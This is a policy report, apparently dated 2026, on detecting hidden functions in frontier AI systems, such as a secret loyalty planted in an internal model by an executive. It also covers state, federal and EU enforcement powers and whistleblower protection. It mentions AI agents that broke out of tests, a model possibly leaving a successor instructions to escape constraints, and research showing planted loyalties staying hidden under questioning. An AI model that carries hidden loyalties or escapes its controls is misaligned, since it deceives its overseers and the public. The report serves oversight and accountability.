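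The bill also covers more hidden functions than SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with developing or releasing a cyber weapon, even when a person is in charge, so a company would find it harder to leave the chief executive's unfiltered hacking tool out of its assessments. Any unauthorised change to a frontier model's weights would be a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt. A company that discovered a loyalty planted by an executive would have 72 hours to report it, but this rule would not apply if the company had authorised the loyalty.

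Military customers could still receive a model without the public knowing. If a developer supplied a model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, it could delay publishing its report on the model, provided that it sent the report to the Commerce Department. At least one official outside the company and the military would therefore know about the model.

The bill's general ban on false statements is narrower than the one in California's SB 53, which covers everything a company says about catastrophic risk. The bill's ban covers only the report that a developer publishes when it releases a model, and applies only if the developer knows the statement is false. The largest companies also must not misrepresent facts in the reports they send to the Commerce Department after each assessment. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the bill is meant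 to override closely related state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, auditors would gain access, but California could lose its broader ban.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. By 18 November, the bill had 11 co-sponsors but had not become law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but is unsure of their scope and timing because the parties will share power.

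Anthropic has been promoting its own bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report based on three people with knowledge of the effort. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the company as well as its models, so they might learn about internal systems. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have 72 hours to tell the department. An AI company could pay its evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

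For now, the federal government relies mostly on voluntary promises such as the White House accord, which a company could ignore without breaking any law.

### The operator writes its own list

Suppose the company in the running example is subject to all three state laws in 2028. One of its executives has spent a weekend fine-tuning the master system to be loyal to him, and the safety team does not know. During the year, the team sends each state four honest summaries of its assessments, none of which mentions the loyalty. The Illinois auditor compares the summaries with the assessments, finds that they match, and reports that the company has substantially complied.

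The company may not have broken the ban on false statements, because the safety team wrote the summaries in good faith. A court would have to decide whether the executive's knowledge counts as the company's. If all the senior managers had known, the company would have lied, but the states would have received the same summaries. In either case, the authorities would need a tip from an insider, whom SB 53 might protect, or some other reason to investigate.

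The company is also the first to decide whether the law covers a model. It knows how many operations it used for training, and regulators usually do not. The California Legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify that a model or developer is covered.

The threshold will probably also miss more systems over time. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with about a tenth of the computation in two years. The new model would fall outside all three state laws unless lawmakers lowered the threshold. A company could then keep a very capable internal system and truthfully tell the states that it was not a frontier model.

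Regulators could begin by requiring a complete list of systems. The Illinois agency could use its power over the disclosure statement to ask for every model above the threshold, how much computation each one used and which chips it used. The company might challenge this in court, since the other items in the statement concern its identity, owners and contacts. A list would give the auditor something specific to check, and leaving out a model would make the statement false. But she would still need records from chipmakers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers to discover the omission, and none of the three state laws requires those companies to answer her.

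## What can authorities do if the operator refuses, lies or is the government?

If an operator refuses to answer an auditor, the auditor can only report the refusal. Some public authorities can order the operator to answer and punish it for refusing or lying. The European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began using such powers on leading AI companies in the second half of 2026. So far they have mostly asked about AI agents that broke out of tests, and neither has announced finding a hidden function.

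### How the European Union can escalate

The AI Office starts with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Officials can ask for the documents that the Act already requires and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance (SpringLex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). In the running example, they could use that phrase to demand a list of every model the company has trained and the computing power each one used. The company might reply that the Act does not cover a system it keeps to itself.

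If the answers are inadequate, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. The Commission can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel, according to the text quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It can appoint outside experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses access can be fined, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Draft procedural rules described in MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* would extend access to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, which would be deeper technical access than Anthropic has announced giving METR.

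Officials can only evaluate a model they already know about. To find others, they would want to enter the company's offices and question staff. Mondaq reports that the AI Office can do both, but only when it is investigating certain AI systems, such as products that a company builds on its own model. In the running example, inspectors could therefore enter the offices to investigate the assistant, but perhaps not to investigate the master system alone.

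The Commission can also order corrective measures. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A recall would do little about a model that the company never sold. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or obstructing an investigation. The company can respond before the Commission decides, and can challenge the fine in court. The Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, so a company can't withhold source code just because it is valuable.

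Customers can help start this process. According to Mondaq, businesses that build products on someone else's model have a legal right to complain to the AI Office. For example, a firm whose purchasing software runs on the assistant might notice that the software keeps recommending the chief executive's suppliers. The firm's records could give officials grounds for a first request.

### What the Commission has done so far

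In May 2026, before these powers took effect, the Commission relied on companies to offer it access to their models. OpenAI offered access to a cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The powers began on 2 August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). On 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding requests. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

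OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their agents' break-ins over the summer. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office sent both companies further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) adds that officials had learned of some cases from the press.

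*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the new questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

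This is quick for a new regulator, but the companies had disclosed the main incidents themselves. If the companies had hidden them, officials would not have known what to ask. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare. They argue that the EU should learn to verify claims about computing use and test results. The Commission is at least building its own secure test environments, according to etailment.

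The case may also help settle whether the Act covers master systems. Some lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers testing. Bloomberg's sources say the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission wins that argument, an operator will find it harder to exempt its master system by calling it a research project.

### Three American ways to get the documents

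The FTC, Congress and the courts can each compel a company to hand over records, with different protections for its secrets:

| Tool | What it takes to start | If the company refuses | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC demand | An investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices | The FTC asks a federal court to order compliance; ignoring the order is contempt of court | The FTC may not publish them, but can share them with Congress |
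| Congressional subpoena | A committee investigating a subject on which Congress could legislate | The full chamber can refer the company for prosecution or go to court | The committee decides; companies usually negotiate private viewing or redactions |
| Court discovery | A lawsuit with a plausible claim | The judge can impose costs, treat disputed facts as proven or decide the case against the company | The judge can restrict them to the other side's lawyers and experts |

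The FTC's investigation became public in September, and Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that it had begun earlier in the year. On 15 October, Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, revealed that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* says each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC also plans to question senior executives and send demands to other AI companies.

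Consumer law fits many hidden functions better than state laws on catastrophic risk do. A company that advertises impartial advice while its assistant quietly favours the chief executive's suppliers is deceiving customers, and regulators can act on that without showing that 50 people might die. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order forbidding the practice, and the company then risks penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation.

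METR's files could help the FTC check the companies' answers, because METR has read documents that the public has not. But including METR could also hurt, because companies may show an auditor less if they expect the auditor's notes to end up with a regulator.

Congress will become much more active when Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether one model had left instructions to help the next escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). OpenAI could legally have ignored the questions because Democrats were in the minority. Once in control, Democrats will be able to compel answers, and Senator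 Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas Congress will issue.

Their promises about AI companies are still fairly general. Representative Greg Casar wants chief executives to testify under oath (Barrientos, *Big Tech CEOs Could Soon Be Forced to Testify Under Oath*). House committee leaders have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them (National Law Review, *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*). Many of the most recent promises in Hendrix and Jackson's tracker concern Nvidia and its chip sales to China (*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026).

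Congress's interest in Nvidia could help an auditor look for an undeclared system, because a committee can subpoena chipmakers and cloud companies directly. On 19 November, a House committee chairman released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. A committee could request records of sales to American AI companies and compare them with what those companies had declared.

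Committees also question people in private through transcribed interviews, in which a witness answers voluntarily while a court reporter records every word. Legal 500's *Democrats Win Big* (2026) reports that committees increasingly use these interviews, and that some witnesses' statements have led to referrals to federal authorities. An engineer could explain what the company's documents leave out in such an interview.

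Enforcement is the weak point. When a chamber refers someone for contempt, the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro each served four months in prison for defying subpoenas about the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, but prosecutors declined to charge two other former White House officials. Going to court is slow, and the House took about two years to get testimony from Don McGahn, a former White House counsel. According to National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress*, companies usually give in sooner because they have more to lose than an administration does. But a company with allies in the White House might risk waiting.

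Court discovery can provide the deepest access, since the other side's experts may examine source code under a judge's supervision. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. If that case proceeds, they can demand documents relevant to their claims, but they can't search the whole company for anything suspicious. A customer who suspects a secret loyalty but has no evidence would probably lose before discovery began.

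Individuals face heavier penalties for lying. Knowingly making a material false statement to the FTC or a congressional investigation can bring up to five years in prison, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20. A prosecutor still has to prove what the person knew, so the safety team that sincerely denied the executive's secret loyalty would have committed no crime.

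### Would a fine deter a dishonest operator?

A fine deters an operator only if its expected cost is greater than what the secret is worth. For a company with $50 billion of turnover, the EU's 3% maximum is $1.5 billion. If the company thinks it has a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected cost is:

0.20 × $1.5 billion = $300 million

A hidden function worth more than $300 million would therefore be profitable on average, even if the Commission always imposed the maximum fine. If the function were worth $1 billion and the chance of detection were 20%, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion, or 10% of turnover, to make hiding it unprofitable. With a fine of 3% of turnover, the chance of detection would have to exceed 67%.

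A company can also expect a smaller fine for lying than for refusing. Officials notice a refusal immediately, so a company that refuses to answer faces a near-certain fine of up to $1.5 billion. If it hands over a false list of models, its expected fine is only $300 million. Because the same ceiling applies to both offences, the Commission has limited room to punish lies more harshly and would do better to make them easier to catch. If compute accounting and suppliers' records raised the chance of detection to 40%, the expected fine for lying would double to $600 million without any change in the law.

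These calculations treat the company as a single person. In the running example, the chief executive would benefit from the model's loyalty while the shareholders paid the fine. He might fear prison much more. If he wanted the model's loyalty so that he could seize power, a fine would hardly deter him, because he would not expect anyone to be able to collect it.

The expected cost also excludes losses from customers who might leave and cases other governments might bring. The 20% is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many hidden functions have escaped detection.

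### Penalties that don't require finding the secret

American regulators did not yet know how Volkswagen's software worked when they threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 cars, and the company then admitted its deception. A regulator could similarly let an AI company sell its assistant only while the company maintained an audited list of all its systems, published commitments to the versions in use and let inspectors check its chips. If the company had a turnover of $50 billion and a fifth of it came from the EU, losing that market would cost $10 billion a year, more than six times the maximum fine.

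Permission to sell the assistant should depend on what the company discloses about all its systems, including those it never sells. In a framework described by MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, proposes independent audits before companies release certain frontier models, along with access for testers. If only a release triggers an audit, the master system in the running example escapes it. Requiring a complete inventory of systems before the company can sell the assistant would remove the advantage of keeping the master system internal. Any such law would need 60 votes in the Senate and could face a presidential veto.

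The main objection is that an honest company can't prove it has no hidden functions. A regulator that demanded such proof could exclude any company it disliked. The conditions therefore need to be things an honest company can do, such as keeping records and admitting inspectors. The company also needs a quick appeal to an independent judge.

It is harder to deal with an operator that leaves. It could move its training abroad or withdraw from a small market altogether, and customers there would lose the product. Most companies would hesitate to leave a market as large as the EU. But Bloomberg reports that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, so excluding an American company could provoke retaliation. Inventories can also leak. Regulators could reduce that risk by examining the full inventory on the company's premises and keeping only a commitment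 to it.

When governments are customers, they can impose many of the same conditions by contract, without passing a new law. A contract could require the supplier to disclose every account exempt from its filters, preserve the weights and let an independent auditor inspect the system. It could also require the supplier to certify that it knows of no undisclosed loyalty in the system. In the United States, a supplier that knowingly uses a false certification to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's losses.

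Procurement conditions may put only modest direct financial pressure on an operator. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, which is at most 0.4% of the turnover in the example. The conditions would matter more if banks, hospitals and other governments copied them. Losing a contract is less drastic than being banned from a market, so courts generally demand less proof. The lower standard of proof makes procurement easier to abuse, because an official could quietly use the same bargaining power to demand a hidden function.

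A regulator can also treat a refusal as evidence against the operator. Similarly, when a party to an American lawsuit deliberately destroys electronic evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost material was unfavourable to that party. A refusal should count for less if honest operators often refuse too.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has a hidden function, and expects 80% of companies with one to refuse inspection. If 20% of honest companies would also refuse, perhaps to protect their weights from theft, a refusal raises her estimate to:

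(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 31%

That is enough to justify closer inspection, but not a finding of guilt. Suppose she offers to inspect in a secure room from which nothing can be copied, and only 2% of honest companies still refuse. A refusal would then raise her estimate to about 82%. Good protection for trade secrets therefore makes a refusal stronger evidence of guilt, because it removes the best innocent reason for refusing.

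An auditor who is refused access should still let the operator explain itself, particularly if secrecy law forbids it to cooperate. The fairest consequence is usually to withhold something, such as a clean audit report or a contract, until she can inspect. These measures don't help if the operator agrees to everything but shows her a false inventory.

### When the government is the operator

All these tools depend on the government wanting to find the hidden function. In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman question whether it always does. They write that the executive branch has good reason to look for models that secretly serve their developer or a foreign state, but no such reason to look for models that serve the executive itself. Yet the American bodies best placed to test frontier models, including the Commerce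 Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, all belong to the executive branch.

The executive also has a great deal of influence over AI companies because it awards contracts, controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues add that a firm hoping for faster approval might bias its model to please officials without being asked.

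This is an argument about incentives, with no example of an American administration planting a loyalty in a model. It also treats the executive as more united than it is. Career officials may object, agencies compete, and a new president would want to find any model loyal to the last one. But that search might come years too late, and a model loyal to whoever holds the presidency would suit the new president too.

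Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, either in an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, the advisory body that Congress closed in 1995. The team would have legal authority to test models used in government, including ordinary commercial ones, and would report to Congress and, where possible, the public. Until then, they want independent researchers to test the commercial models, since many officials use the same versions as everyone else.

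The proposal would assign the search to people with a reason to do it. The team would start with a short list of suspects, such as the president, senior officials and their party. That would help, but the loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted usually stayed hidden under questioning even when the auditor knew the beneficiary's name. Dillingham and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they suggest that a company under pressure could credibly reply that testers would detect any hidden objective. The team would also need the weights and training data. It would learn nothing about a separate version on a classified military network by testing the commercial version.

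Classification is probably the greatest obstacle. Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but their staff do, and the executive largely decides who gets a clearance and which programmes they may know about. For some covert operations, it can notify only eight congressional leaders, who may have nobody with them able to examine a model. Courts offer little help, because the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. Western intelligence agencies hid their ownership of Crypto AG from the public for half a century.

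Congress could require the executive to disclose the existence of every such system to a few cleared members of Congress's technical team, even if their access to the details is limited. The team could then report how many systems it could not test. A president determined to conceal a system could break that law, but would need more officials to help.

Finding experts would be harder than getting them clearances. The team would need researchers who can inspect weights, a secure place to do it and enough chips to run a frontier model. AI companies pay these researchers far more than Congress does, and METR and Apollo are already short of them. Congress could give outside evaluators clearances for particular projects, provided they don't depend on the executive branch for other work. The team also needs to answer to both parties. Otherwise the majority could have it test whether a model is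 loyal to the president but not whether it is loyal to the majority's own leaders.

Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could do some of this work. Most large federal agencies have an inspector general, who investigates the agency from the inside. The GAO is an audit office that works for Congress.

| | Inspector general | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the head | The president | Congress |
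| Access | The agency's records and staff; can subpoena documents from contractors | Agency records, with limited power to force disclosure of foreign intelligence |
| Most useful for | Finding a system or account that the agency's leaders never declared | Reporting on a system that serves the president |
| Main weakness | The president may dismiss whoever investigates him | Depends on agencies to reveal what exists |

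An inspector general has a better chance of finding an undeclared system, since she can question the technicians and demand the contractor's invoices. But her independence is fragile. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued. At some agencies, including the Defense Department, the head can also stop an investigation to protect national security, but must then tell Congress that he has done so.

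The head of the GAO serves a 15-year term, which makes him much harder to intimidate. The GAO already has staff who assess technology, so it might be the easiest place to put the new team. The team could test the models while inspectors general looked for systems missing from the list. Neither arrangement would offer much protection in a country where the ruling party controls the legislature and appoints the auditors.

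Congress can also attach conditions to the budget, for instance by forbidding agencies to spend money on any AI system that Congress's technical team has not been allowed to examine. Like a procurement condition, this works even if nobody has found a hidden function. However, an AI system can cost an agency almost nothing. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1. The condition would therefore have to cover using a system as well as spending money on it.

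## What protects insiders who reveal a hidden function?

An engineer who has seen a hidden function can spare an auditor most of the search. If the engineer names the beneficiary of a secret loyalty and the condition that activates it, the auditor only has to compare the beneficiary with somebody similar. Lamerton and Roger measured rates of 18% against at most 8% with both facts known. At those rates, about 350 conversations, instead of the 200,000 estimated earlier, would give the auditor an 80% chance of showing the difference.

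Insiders are even more useful when the function is outside the declared model. No test will find an unfiltered account or an undeclared system, but a technician can tell the auditor which building and row of servers to inspect. A technician who does so may lose a job, shares and sometimes a visa, and legal protection is uneven.

### Who may report what, and to whom

California's SB 53 protects some AI company employees who report dangers. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the main proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in 2025 with support from both parties.

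Grassley tried to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its protections could also become law through the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text in June as an amendment to that bill, which Congress treats as essential. Like the FRONTIER Act, both versions will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January.

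| | SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current, former and prospective staff; contractors; suppliers' staff; shareholders; colleagues who help | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
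| To whom | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues who can investigate | The company's own channel or public authorities; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues who can act |
| Main remedies | A court order to stop retaliation, even before trial; legal fees | Interim relief and compensation under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

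SB 53, the federal bill and EU law all protect people who make an honest mistake, provided they had reasonable grounds for what they reported. They also make it easier to show why the company fired an employee, which is the hardest thing to prove. Under SB 53 and the federal bill, she need only show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. In the EU, courts presume retaliation once she shows that she made a report and then suffered some harm at work.

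### An instruction that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer who maintains the master system's servers finds an undisclosed line in its standing instructions. The line is an instruction to favour the chief executive's preferred projects whenever managers ask for advice, and never to mention the line. No customer uses the system, the company has never promised anyone that the system's advice is neutral, and the instruction breaks no specific law.

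SB 53 would probably not protect the engineer. It covers employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include someone who maintains servers. Biased advice about projects is also very unlikely to reach the law's threshold of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. She would have a stronger case if the company had stated in its published safety framework that it reviews every instruction given to its internal systems. The hidden instruction might then show that the company had made a false statement about its compliance, which SB 53 forbids, but she would still have to be a covered employee.

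If she works in the company's Paris office, the Directive gives her a better argument. She could say that the instruction defeats the purpose of the AI Act even if it breaches no particular article. The company would reply that the Act does not apply to a system it keeps to itself. Even if the company is right, the Directive protects her if she reasonably believed that her report fell within the Directive's scope. An engineer in San Francisco could send the same report to the AI Office, which has run an anonymous channel since November 2025. But she would have trouble using European law to get her job back in California.

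The proposed federal Act could protect the engineer even if the instruction broke no law, which Sayidali and colleagues consider the Act's most important feature. However, the engineer would have to reasonably believe that the instruction posed a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An instruction to favour the chief executive's projects would probably not qualify, but one to obey him over the security team during cyber operations might.

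Even then, the bill protects her only if the company also failed to "appropriately respond". *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, recommends that Congress delete this condition. It points out that the bill never defines an appropriate response, so a company could defend itself with a cosmetic one. In the example, the company might open an internal review, ask the engineer to wait, and then argue that it was already responding when she went to Congress.

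Government employees can have broader rights. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act already protects disclosures of substantial and specific dangers and of abuse of authority, which would probably include a model that secretly served the president. But the act excludes the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies, where a secret master system is perhaps most likely. Their staff can go to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, though they risk prison if they give classified information to a newspaper.

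### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after investigating their contacts with an outsider. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

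The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected the leaker was Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

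OpenAI says the people it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but has not published details. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, although this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

All three deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs, so Korbak had a work reason to talk to him, and did so on Signal and OpenAI's Slack. Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.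 Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not released its evidence and the messages that might have settled the matter were set to delete automatically. Nothing made public suggests that the researchers had found a hidden function. The case still matters to auditors because talking to METR was part of Korbak's job, and he says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups.

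Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell. If OpenAI fired Korbak for what he told METR, those conversations alone would probably give him no claim under SB 53. His internal warnings about monitoring might support a claim if he reasonably believed they revealed a danger serious enough for the law to cover.

Staff at evaluation groups have a similar problem. Gitau and colleagues explain that if an evaluator discovers that an AI company has misreported test results, the bill would not protect her from retaliation by that company, because she works for the evaluation group. They would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

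The EU Directive offers a partial solution because it lets a company appoint an outside body, including an auditor, to run its internal reporting channel. An employee who used that channel to report a breach would have the same protection as one who went to a manager. Audit contracts elsewhere could copy this by naming the auditor as an approved recipient of reports and forbidding the operator from punishing anyone who contacts her. Such a contract would be weaker than a statute, but it would have given Korbak a written rule to rely on.

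The researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October, worried that the company would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, naming it one of four assessors in November, but limited which employees the assessors may speak to.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They wanted to know by 13 November what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. Their letter also cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. OpenAI did not mention those warnings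 in its August reply to an earlier congressional letter.

### Agreements that buy silence

In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues note that OpenAI backed down after media coverage, but the law would have given him little protection. Whistleblowers also complained to the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements. According to CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that the agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower reward. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

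SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects, and no contract could waive the rights that the federal bill would create. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to also forbid companies from using such contracts to discourage reports, as SEC rules already do. Engineers may not know that a threatening clause is unenforceable, and many would obey it without asking a lawyer.

Federal trade secret law gives immunity to someone who confidentially tells an official or a lawyer about a secret, but only for the purpose of reporting a suspected violation of law. The engineer in the example can't safely rely on this immunity if she knows that the instruction is lawful.

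This may be why some insiders prefer informal routes. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, cites a Reuters report that several of Kokotajlo's former colleagues have contacted him privately since the Hugging Face attack to share their concerns. Insiders may find a trusted former colleague easier to approach than a regulator, but he can't order the company to open its servers.

### Should anyone pay for reports?

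The SEC pays people whose original information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. They receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected and can stay anonymous if they report through a lawyer.

Such rewards have to be large to make up for the risk. Suppose an engineer expects to lose $2 million in shares if she reports, and thinks there is a 5% chance that her report will lead to a reward. To break even on average, she needs a reward of:

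$2 million ÷ 0.05 = $40 million

For an insider to receive a $40 million reward, the company would have to pay about $133 million in sanctions at the maximum reward rate of 30%, or $400 million at a rate of 10%. Protection from retaliation reduces what the insider stands to lose, so a much smaller reward may be enough to persuade her to report. Many people would also report for reasons other than money.

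The SEC programme can't reward a report about a lawful instruction, because there would be no penalty to share. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not pay rewards either. Legal 500 points to the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on behalf of the US government and keep part of the money recovered. If a supplier had falsely certified to a government customer that it knew of no undisclosed loyalty in its system, an engineer who proved this could usually claim 15% to 30% of the recovery. Strict certificates in government contracts would therefore give insiders a financial reason to report functions that no AI law forbids.

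For their highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues would reward insiders who report unrecorded computing. The auditor could check such a report against power, storage and network records without first deciding whether the computing was illegal. But if the reward depended only on chip-hours, reporting a weekend job that planted a secret loyalty would earn almost nothing. The reward should therefore also depend on what the unrecorded job did. Anyone who secretly runs a job and then reports it should not qualify, but an engineer who ran one on a manager's orders should.

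### Checking a report without exposing its source

Some reports will be wrong, and a few people will lie to hurt a manager, help a competitor or win a reward. The EU Directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly make false reports. Penalties for honest mistakes would be a bad idea, because an engineer usually sees only part of a system and can't rule out an innocent explanation.

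The auditor should treat a report as a reason to investigate, whatever the engineer's motive. But an engineer with enough access could have written the incriminating instruction herself. Version histories can show who added a line and when, as they did at FTX, and the auditor can compare them with backups the engineer could not have changed.

An auditor's first request could reveal who talked to her. If only four people can open the file containing the hidden instruction, and the auditor asks for that file the morning after meeting one of them, the chief executive will probably guess the source. She should instead ask for the instructions of every system, or include the file in a random sample large enough to look routine. Regularly interviewing many employees also makes the source harder to identify. Protecting insiders this way is very difficult at OpenAI, where assessors have to involve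 the company if an unapproved employee contacts them.

### When there are too few witnesses

Suppose each person who knows about a hidden function has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If five know, it is about 5%. Better laws and rewards that tripled each person's chance of reporting would raise the figure for five people to only 14%.

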